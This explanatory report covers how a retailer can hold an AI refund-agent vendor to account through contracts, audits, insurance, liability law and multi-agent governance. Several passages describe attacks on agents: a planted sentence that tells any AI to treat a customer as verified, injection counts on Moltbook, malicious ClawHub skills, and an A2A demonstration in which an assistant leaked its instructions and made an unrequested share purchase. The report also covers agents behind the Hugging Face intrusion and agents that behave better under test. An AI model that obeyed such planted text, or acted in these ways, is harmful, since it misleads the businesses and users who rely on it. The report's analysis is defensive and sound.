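- A customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider gets one payment with either model, so it chooses the model with the lower cost per success. In their data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much. Reaching a success with Opus therefore cost about 2.8 times as much.
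- A customer pays only if every task succeeds and leaves after the first failure. The provider then never gets paid, whichever model it uses, so it might as well use the cheap one.

The refund contract would resemble the second case if the retailer paid a bonus only for a perfect record and left after the first wrong refund. Velasevic and colleagues instead tie the payment to a running statistical test of whether the results look like the better model's or the cheaper one's. The incentive then holds whenever the customer leaves. The customer has to budget more if the better model costs more or the two models are hard to tell apart.

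### What a certificate covers

A small retailer may not be able to afford to audit a vendor itself, so vendors offer reports and certificates from auditors they have hired. The most common one for software services in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's controls for security and, optionally, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of these controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

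Suppose the refund vendor has a Type 2 report for its "customer support platform" from January to June 2026. If it launched the refund agent in September, the report doesn't cover the agent. Such reports can also leave out suppliers, perhaps including the company that runs the model. The retailer has to read the report's system description, dates and exclusions. Even a report with no exclusions doesn't establish whether the agent judges torn linings correctly, because it assesses controls, such as who can change the agent's instructions.

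AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a newer standard for agents themselves. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. A certificate lasts a year, and the vendor must repeat technical tests at least quarterly to keep it. This standard addresses the retailer's questions more directly, but a vendor could still change the model the day after a test, and a general test wouldn't include the retailer's own refund rules.

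The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) covers platforms that combine models and services from several suppliers. The guidelines call for an independent assessment of complete workflows at least once a year. Under the guidelines, auditors should check whether earlier assessments included connected third-party models, whether contracts pass obligations down to sub-vendors, and whether the platform tracks changes to component versions. They should also simulate a misbehaving agent to confirm that the platform can freeze or disable it.

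These guidelines apply to the company that runs the retailer's platform more than to the refund vendor. They are most useful to the retailer as a list of questions, because an auditor who follows them still depends on what each supplier agrees to show.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the terms of access matter. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms in unusual detail.

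| Term of access | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|
| Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour | No findings on whether safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate |
| Three people for six days | AI agents did much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the investigators could check only some of it |
| Data from OpenAI on request, with no direct access to its systems | The investigators relied on OpenAI to retrieve the records |
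| No queries to the main model involved | They could study what it had done but not test it themselves |
| OpenAI's right to remove non-public information | OpenAI cut or paraphrased some details, though the investigators reported no undisclosed cuts that mattered to their conclusions |

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. In the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the earlier set. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after each return visit. If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions would have rested on a much narrower sample.

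The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they acknowledge that they might not have noticed. They also note that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. In some decisions about the report, they considered that their conduct might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

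OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or verify it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that fully investigating the incident, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

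After an incident, a retailer would have less bargaining power than METR had, so it should agree on access with the vendor beforehand. If the vendor's agent paid 400 wrong refunds in one night, the retailer would want its auditor to choose which records to examine, ask questions nobody had anticipated and report the findings without the vendor's approval. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement to protect the vendor's trade secrets.

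### Insurance for agents

Insurance can pay for damage that the other measures fail to prevent. It suits rare, large losses better than frequent, small ones. If the agent wrongly grants 1% of claims at $140 each, the retailer loses $14,000 a month, which it can predict and include in its prices. A leak of thousands of customers' photographs is rarer but could cost far more than the vendor can afford.

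An ordinary liability policy may not cover an AI agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI losses from general liability policies. Specialist cover is growing. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI errors, and the company behind AIUC-1 sells insurance linked to its certificate. The retailer should ask for the vendor's policy itself and check whether it names the refund agent, covers money paid out by mistake, and pays for harm to customers as well as to the vendor. It should also check whether changing the model would end the vendor's cover.

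Insurers face the retailer's problem too, because a vendor could declare a reliable model to get a lower premium and then run a cheaper one. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the insurer check the declared model against how often the agent fails or attempts destructive actions. It proves that a large enough penalty for false declarations makes honesty the vendor's best choice. The design is theoretical, and an insurer would need many observations to tell two similar models apart.

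### Laws in December 2026

Few of the laws now in force would help the retailer check its vendor.

| Law | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on financial firms' technology suppliers (DORA) | Since 17 January 2025 | Financial firms must put certain terms into supplier contracts |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents |
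| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Since 2 August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software makers, owe compensation for harm from defects without proof of fault |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | Stricter duties for AI in listed fields, such as hiring and credit |

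The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*) and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

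COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. If the refund agent asks a customer for a receipt, it must therefore be clear to the customer that they are dealing with an AI system. Refund decisions are not on the high-risk list, so even the later rules would probably not require the vendor to show the retailer how its agent works.

DORA goes further, but only for banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies. Their contracts must state where a supplier processes data, what service levels it guarantees, how it will help after an incident and when the customer can terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier. The retailer can't invoke DORA unless it runs a financial business, but a vendor that also serves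 banks may already have accepted such terms.

SB 53 wouldn't help the retailer either, because it defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face intrusion did not trigger the law's reporting duty.

### Who pays when the agent errs

The retailer sold the torn coat, so if the law or its own terms entitle the customer to $140, the retailer owes that money even if the vendor's agent refused the claim. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

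A related California law, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else shares the blame.

The new EU Product Liability Directive adds a claim against the vendor. It covers damage to people, not to companies, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand is liable for injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of private data, and can't use a contract to avoid that liability to the victim. If the agent told a customer with an open claim to keep using an overheating heater, and the heater caused a burn, the customer might have a claim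 against the vendor. The directive doesn't cover lost money, so a customer who wrongly lost $140 would have no claim under it.

The directive also depends on national laws. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament five days before the deadline. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that might have filled some of the gaps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive such rules.

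| Error | Who owes the victim | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid $140 claim | The retailer owes the customer | The vendor, if the contract says so, up to the cap |
| The agent grants an invalid claim | The retailer is itself the victim | The vendor, up to the cap, or a customer who lied |
| The vendor leaks EU customers' photographs | The vendor, and possibly the retailer, owe the customers | Whoever was at fault, as far as the contract allows |
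| A defect in the agent injures a customer in the EU | The vendor, and possibly a retailer that presents the agent as its own | The vendor or its insurer |

The liability cap applies only between the retailer and the vendor. If 1,000 customers successfully claim $140 each for refunds that the agent wrongly refused, the retailer owes them $140,000. The cap of one month's fees limits what the retailer can recover from the vendor to $30,000, and it may recover nothing if the vendor is bankrupt and uninsured.

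## What changes when agents from many vendors work together?

The retailer's contract binds only one vendor. If that vendor's agent consults a second company's agent, and the second company rents its model from a third, the retailer depends on two companies it has no contract with. The contract's terms on audits, notice periods and liability apply to those companies only if the vendor passes them on.

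### Who can set the rules

The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues describes three settings, each of which allows different checks. Fewer checks are possible when the agents share less governance.

| Setting | Basis for trust | Refund example | Checks that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | It chose and configured every agent | The retailer runs both the refund agent and a fraud-checking agent | Complete logs, tests of the whole system, one command that stops every agent |
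| Shared rules | An agreement between the companies, or a platform that mediates | Retailer, vendor and fraud-checking company accept the same terms | Common message formats, joint logs and tests, cancellation periods, a procedure for disputes |
| Open environment | Proof of each claim, or no trust at all | A customer's own AI assistant files the claim | Limits on the retailer's side, checks of signatures and payments, tests against simulated attackers |

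Shared rules consist of an agreement between the companies and infrastructure that automatically enforces part of it. For example, the agreement can define "purchase date", and the message system can reject any claim without one.

A company can be in more than one setting without realising it. The retailer may think its refund system involves only one vendor, but once customers let AI assistants write their complaints, the system also involves agents that neither the retailer nor the vendor governs. The retailer can't reliably tell which complaints these are because it can't force an assistant to declare itself. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent in an open environment as a possible attacker. A company can either restrict its own agent to a narrow task or rely on identity and reputation systems that other participants have voluntarily adopted. Those systems are still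 largely immature, and a refund agent already has a narrow task.

### One claim through four companies

Suppose the refund agent checks every claim with a fraud-checking agent from another company. The fraud-checking agent gets a suspicion score between 0 and 1 from a third company's model, and reports the claim as suspicious if the score is 0.75 or higher.

1. The platform sends the torn coat claim to the refund agent.
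2. The refund agent writes a summary and sends it to the fraud agent.
3. The fraud agent puts the summary into a prompt and calls the model.
4. The model returns a score, and the fraud agent answers "clear" or "suspicious".
5. The refund agent decides the claim and reports to the platform.

Now suppose the customer bought the coat on 3 April and complained on 20 April. The refund agent writes the purchase date as 03/04/2026, day first. The fraud agent reads the month first and concludes that the customer waited 47 days instead of 17. Because the claim now seems to fall outside the 30-day return period, the model gives it a score of 0.81, and the refund agent refuses an honest customer's claim.

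Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, where two companies use the same term or field with different meanings. A schema check wouldn't catch it, since both readings are valid dates. Later agents can't be relied on to fix such errors either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a three-stage pipeline in which downstream agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier agents' mistakes.

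A planted instruction can spread the same way. Suppose the complaint contains a hidden sentence telling any AI that reads it to treat the customer as verified and to repeat this in its answer. The refund agent copies the sentence into its summary, the model returns a score of 0.10, and the fraud agent answers "clear, verified customer". A refund agent that would have doubted this claim from the customer now receives it from the fraud agent.

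| Company | What its records show after the misread date | What its records show after the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | An order of 3 April and a refusal citing the fraud check | The full complaint and a $140 refund |
| Vendor | "03/04/2026" sent, "suspicious" received | The complaint, the summary and "clear, verified customer" |
| Fraud-checking company | A claim 47 days after purchase, with a score of 0.81 | The summary with the hidden sentence, and a score of 0.10 |
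| Model company | A prompt and a score | A prompt and a score |

In the first case, no company's records contain an obvious error. In the second, the retailer has held the hidden sentence all along but can't see that it influenced anyone.

The retailer's refund tool limits the damage because it still blocks refunds over $200 and second refunds for the same order. The vendor can reduce the risk by sending the fraud agent only the order data it needs, with dates in an agreed format, and accepting only a score in return. Reid and colleagues also suggest tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag at every handoff, which would help investigators find where an instruction entered the chain.

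### Five agents at 99%

If a claim has to pass through five agents that each succeed 99% of the time and fail independently, the chain succeeds about 95.1% of the time (0.99⁵). Of 10,000 claims a month, about 490 would go wrong, compared with 100 for a single agent. For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Agents that share a model don't fail independently. If all five misread the same blurry photographs, they fail on the same claims. If their failures overlap completely, the chain succeeds 99% of the time, compared with about 95.1% if they fail independently. Independence is close to the worst case for a simple chain, in which no two agents fail on the same claim and the chain succeeds 95% of the time.

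Sharing a model does more harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because both may misjudge the same claims. It also makes agents fail at the same time. Suppose the shared model works perfectly on 99 days out of 100, then gets everything wrong for a day after a bad update. Each agent still has a 99% success rate, but on the bad day all of the roughly 333 claims go wrong and no agent in the chain flags them. If the agents failed independently, about 16 claims would go wrong on a typical day.

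The 99% figure may not hold inside a chain anyway. A company usually measures its agent on correct inputs, and a fraud agent that does well on those could be wrong about nearly every claim with a misread date.

### Records that nobody can join

To explain why the torn coat claim was refused, an investigator would have to compare the vendor's records with the fraud-checking company's. The two companies may use different claim numbers and keep their logs for different periods.

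This is hard even inside one company. Solozobov describes a transaction with a fraud score of 0.72, just below the review threshold of 0.75, that later proves fraudulent. Investigators have to work out whether the fault lay in the model's score, in the threshold for that kind of transaction, or in the combination of the two. Separate subsystems may record the score and the threshold in different formats. In the refund chain, the score comes from one company and the threshold from another. If the model company deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer complains after 60, nobody can examine how the model reached its score.

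Reid and colleagues propose a joint audit log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company records what its own agents did, signs the record and adds it to the log. A shared identity system links every agent to the company responsible for it.

But a signed entry, like a vendor's signed report, doesn't prove that the action happened. If the fraud-checking company signs "photograph compared with earlier claims, no match" without comparing anything, the signature is still valid. The company is now on record as making that claim, which helps in a dispute, but the retailer needs other evidence that the comparison took place.

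Even a complete and truthful log may not show who was at fault. For example, one company's agent might write a date in one common format and another company's agent might read it in a different one. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm results from several steps that were each reasonable. The companies therefore have to agree beforehand on who pays for the harm.

### Patterns that no company can see

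Someone could send the same photograph of a torn coat to 20 retailers and claim $140 from each. Each retailer would see only one plausible claim, and the fraudster would collect $2,800 if they all paid.

The proposed remedy is monitoring across all participants and a duty to report incidents to one another. Companies can do some of this without pooling customer data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. The retailers could compare hashes of photographs to find exact copies, but a fraudster could defeat this by cropping the picture. Software that recognises similar pictures would catch more copies, but it would also flag honest customers who bought the same coat.

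Some harmful patterns arise without anyone committing fraud. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. Those algorithms weren't language models, but the case shows why looking for suspicious messages isn't enough. A monitor that sees every price can detect them rising together, but it still has to rule out innocent explanations, such as a rise in crude oil prices.

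Companies that profit from a pattern have little reason to help expose it, so Reid and colleagues want the shared agreement to make data sharing compulsory. They also recommend automatic pauses when a measurement crosses a threshold, and keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't stay just below it. For example, a sudden rise in refund approvals across all retailers could stop payments until someone investigates, but a false alarm would delay every honest customer's refund. In an open environment, no operator sits between the agents to collect the data, and it is unclear what legal protection someone would have if they ordered a pause across many platforms.

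### Systems that nobody can test alone

The retailer can send test claims to measure how the whole chain performs on a given day. It can't make the fraud agent answer late, misread dates or turn hostile to see how the refund agent responds. The refund agent's vendor can test it with a simulated fraud agent, but the results are only as reliable as the vendor's guesses about the real one.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a shared test environment where every company enters its agent. The testers could compromise one agent and see whether the malicious instruction spreads to the others, which tests of single agents can't reliably show.

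The number of combinations to test soon becomes a problem. If five companies each have three versions of their agent in use, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible chains. Bounding each chain's failure rate at about 1% takes 300 tests without a failure, or 72,900 tests in total. The results also go out of date quickly. If each company updates its agent once a month, on different days, some part of the chain changes every six days on average.

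Companies might also submit a version that behaves better in tests than in use, or refuse to let competitors study their agents. An agreement can require companies to take part, but it can't guarantee that the tested agent is the one that handles next month's claims.

### Attacks on Moltbook, ClawHub and A2A sessions

Most of the available counts of attacks between agents come from open platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, Simula, 2026) covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January. It counts 506 posts (2.6%) with instructions meant to manipulate agents that read them. A single account wrote 60 such posts, nearly all identical. The analysis doesn't establish how many agents obeyed the instructions or explain how the researchers identified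 the 506 posts.

Other counts differ widely. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) found injections in 10.07% of 137,014 items. Keane gives a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample, but the reported 4,209 injections among 47,735 items work out to 8.8%. *No Agent's Land* classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts from 17 days as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category than injection.

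The number of agents on such a platform is a poor measure of how many independent parties are there. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only 17,000 human users behind them, an average of about 88 agents per person, according to SecurityWeek. A reputation score that gave each agent a vote would let one person vote many times.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that users can extend with "skills" from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on offer. An AI agent helped with the audit, and a researcher validated every finding. They classed 341 skills, or 12%, as malicious. Most of these included instructions to install an extra program first, and that program stole passwords and other data.

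Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills to what appeared to be one campaign, so the 12% doesn't mean that one publisher in eight was dishonest. Without those 335, 6 of 2,522 skills were malicious, or about 0.2%. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of more than 10,700, which is under 8%. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later cited Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. Koi sells tools that detect such add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

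The evidence on A2A comes from an October 2025 demonstration in which Unit 42 showed how a malicious agent could misuse a conversation that another agent had started. A financial assistant asked a research agent for market news, and the research agent made several requests of its own before it answered. In one trial, the assistant disclosed its instructions and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for.

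The assistant's log recorded the extra exchanges, but a user of an ordinary chat window would probably have seen only the news summary. The retailer is in a similar position, because if the fraud agent manipulated the refund agent this way, the evidence would be in the vendor's log.

Red Hat lists this technique among real incidents, but Unit 42 wrote that it had not seen the technique used in real attacks. Unit 42 also found no flaw in the A2A protocol itself. The attack works because agents tend to trust the agents they cooperate with. According to Unit 42, the best defence is human approval of sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence.

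### Who decides which agents may join

Each of these remedies needs someone to run it, which is the main argument for a central gatekeeper. One operator could verify the companies behind the agents, examine every new version, keep the joint log and withdraw a dangerous agent everywhere at once. On ClawHub, 29 malicious skills had names that imitated the marketplace's own software, and a simple name check might have stopped many of them. Payment networks already play a similar role. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase.

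But people can't review everything by hand. ClawHub had nearly quadrupled by the time of Koi's update. AI also increasingly writes the tools that agents use. The share of MCP servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite.

Automatic review misses some malicious skills and blocks some honest ones. Suppose a scanner had checked the 2,857 skills in Koi's first audit, catching 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would have stopped about 307 of the 341 malicious skills, let 34 through, and blocked about 25 honest ones. A wrongly rejected vendor can go elsewhere if there are several marketplaces, but the rejection could ruin the vendor if every large retailer uses the same marketplace.

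A dominant gatekeeper could also charge more for access. A 15% commission on the refund vendor's $30,000 a month would be $4,500, and the vendor would have to raise its price or cut its costs to cover it, perhaps by using a cheaper model. If the gatekeeper sold its own refund agent, it would have a reason to delay approving a rival's, and its monitoring might show it how the rival's agent works.

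It would be difficult to leave a platform if agents' identities, reputations and logs worked only there. Reid and colleagues warn that the big suppliers' agent systems may adopt incompatible standards, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting their identity systems. Concentrating agents on one platform also creates a single point of failure. Wiz found an exposed key that gave read and write access to Moltbook's entire database, so anyone with the key could have altered posts that agents' owners had already checked.

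Some of a gatekeeper's functions don't require control over the market. Let's Encrypt, for example, issues free certificates to websites without deciding what they may publish. Reid and colleagues see a need for a similar service for agents' identities, but no organisation yet has both the standing and the funding to provide it. Until one does, the retailer can make it easier to leave the marketplace by keeping its own claim records and test cases in a common format, so that it can try another vendor's agent without its help.
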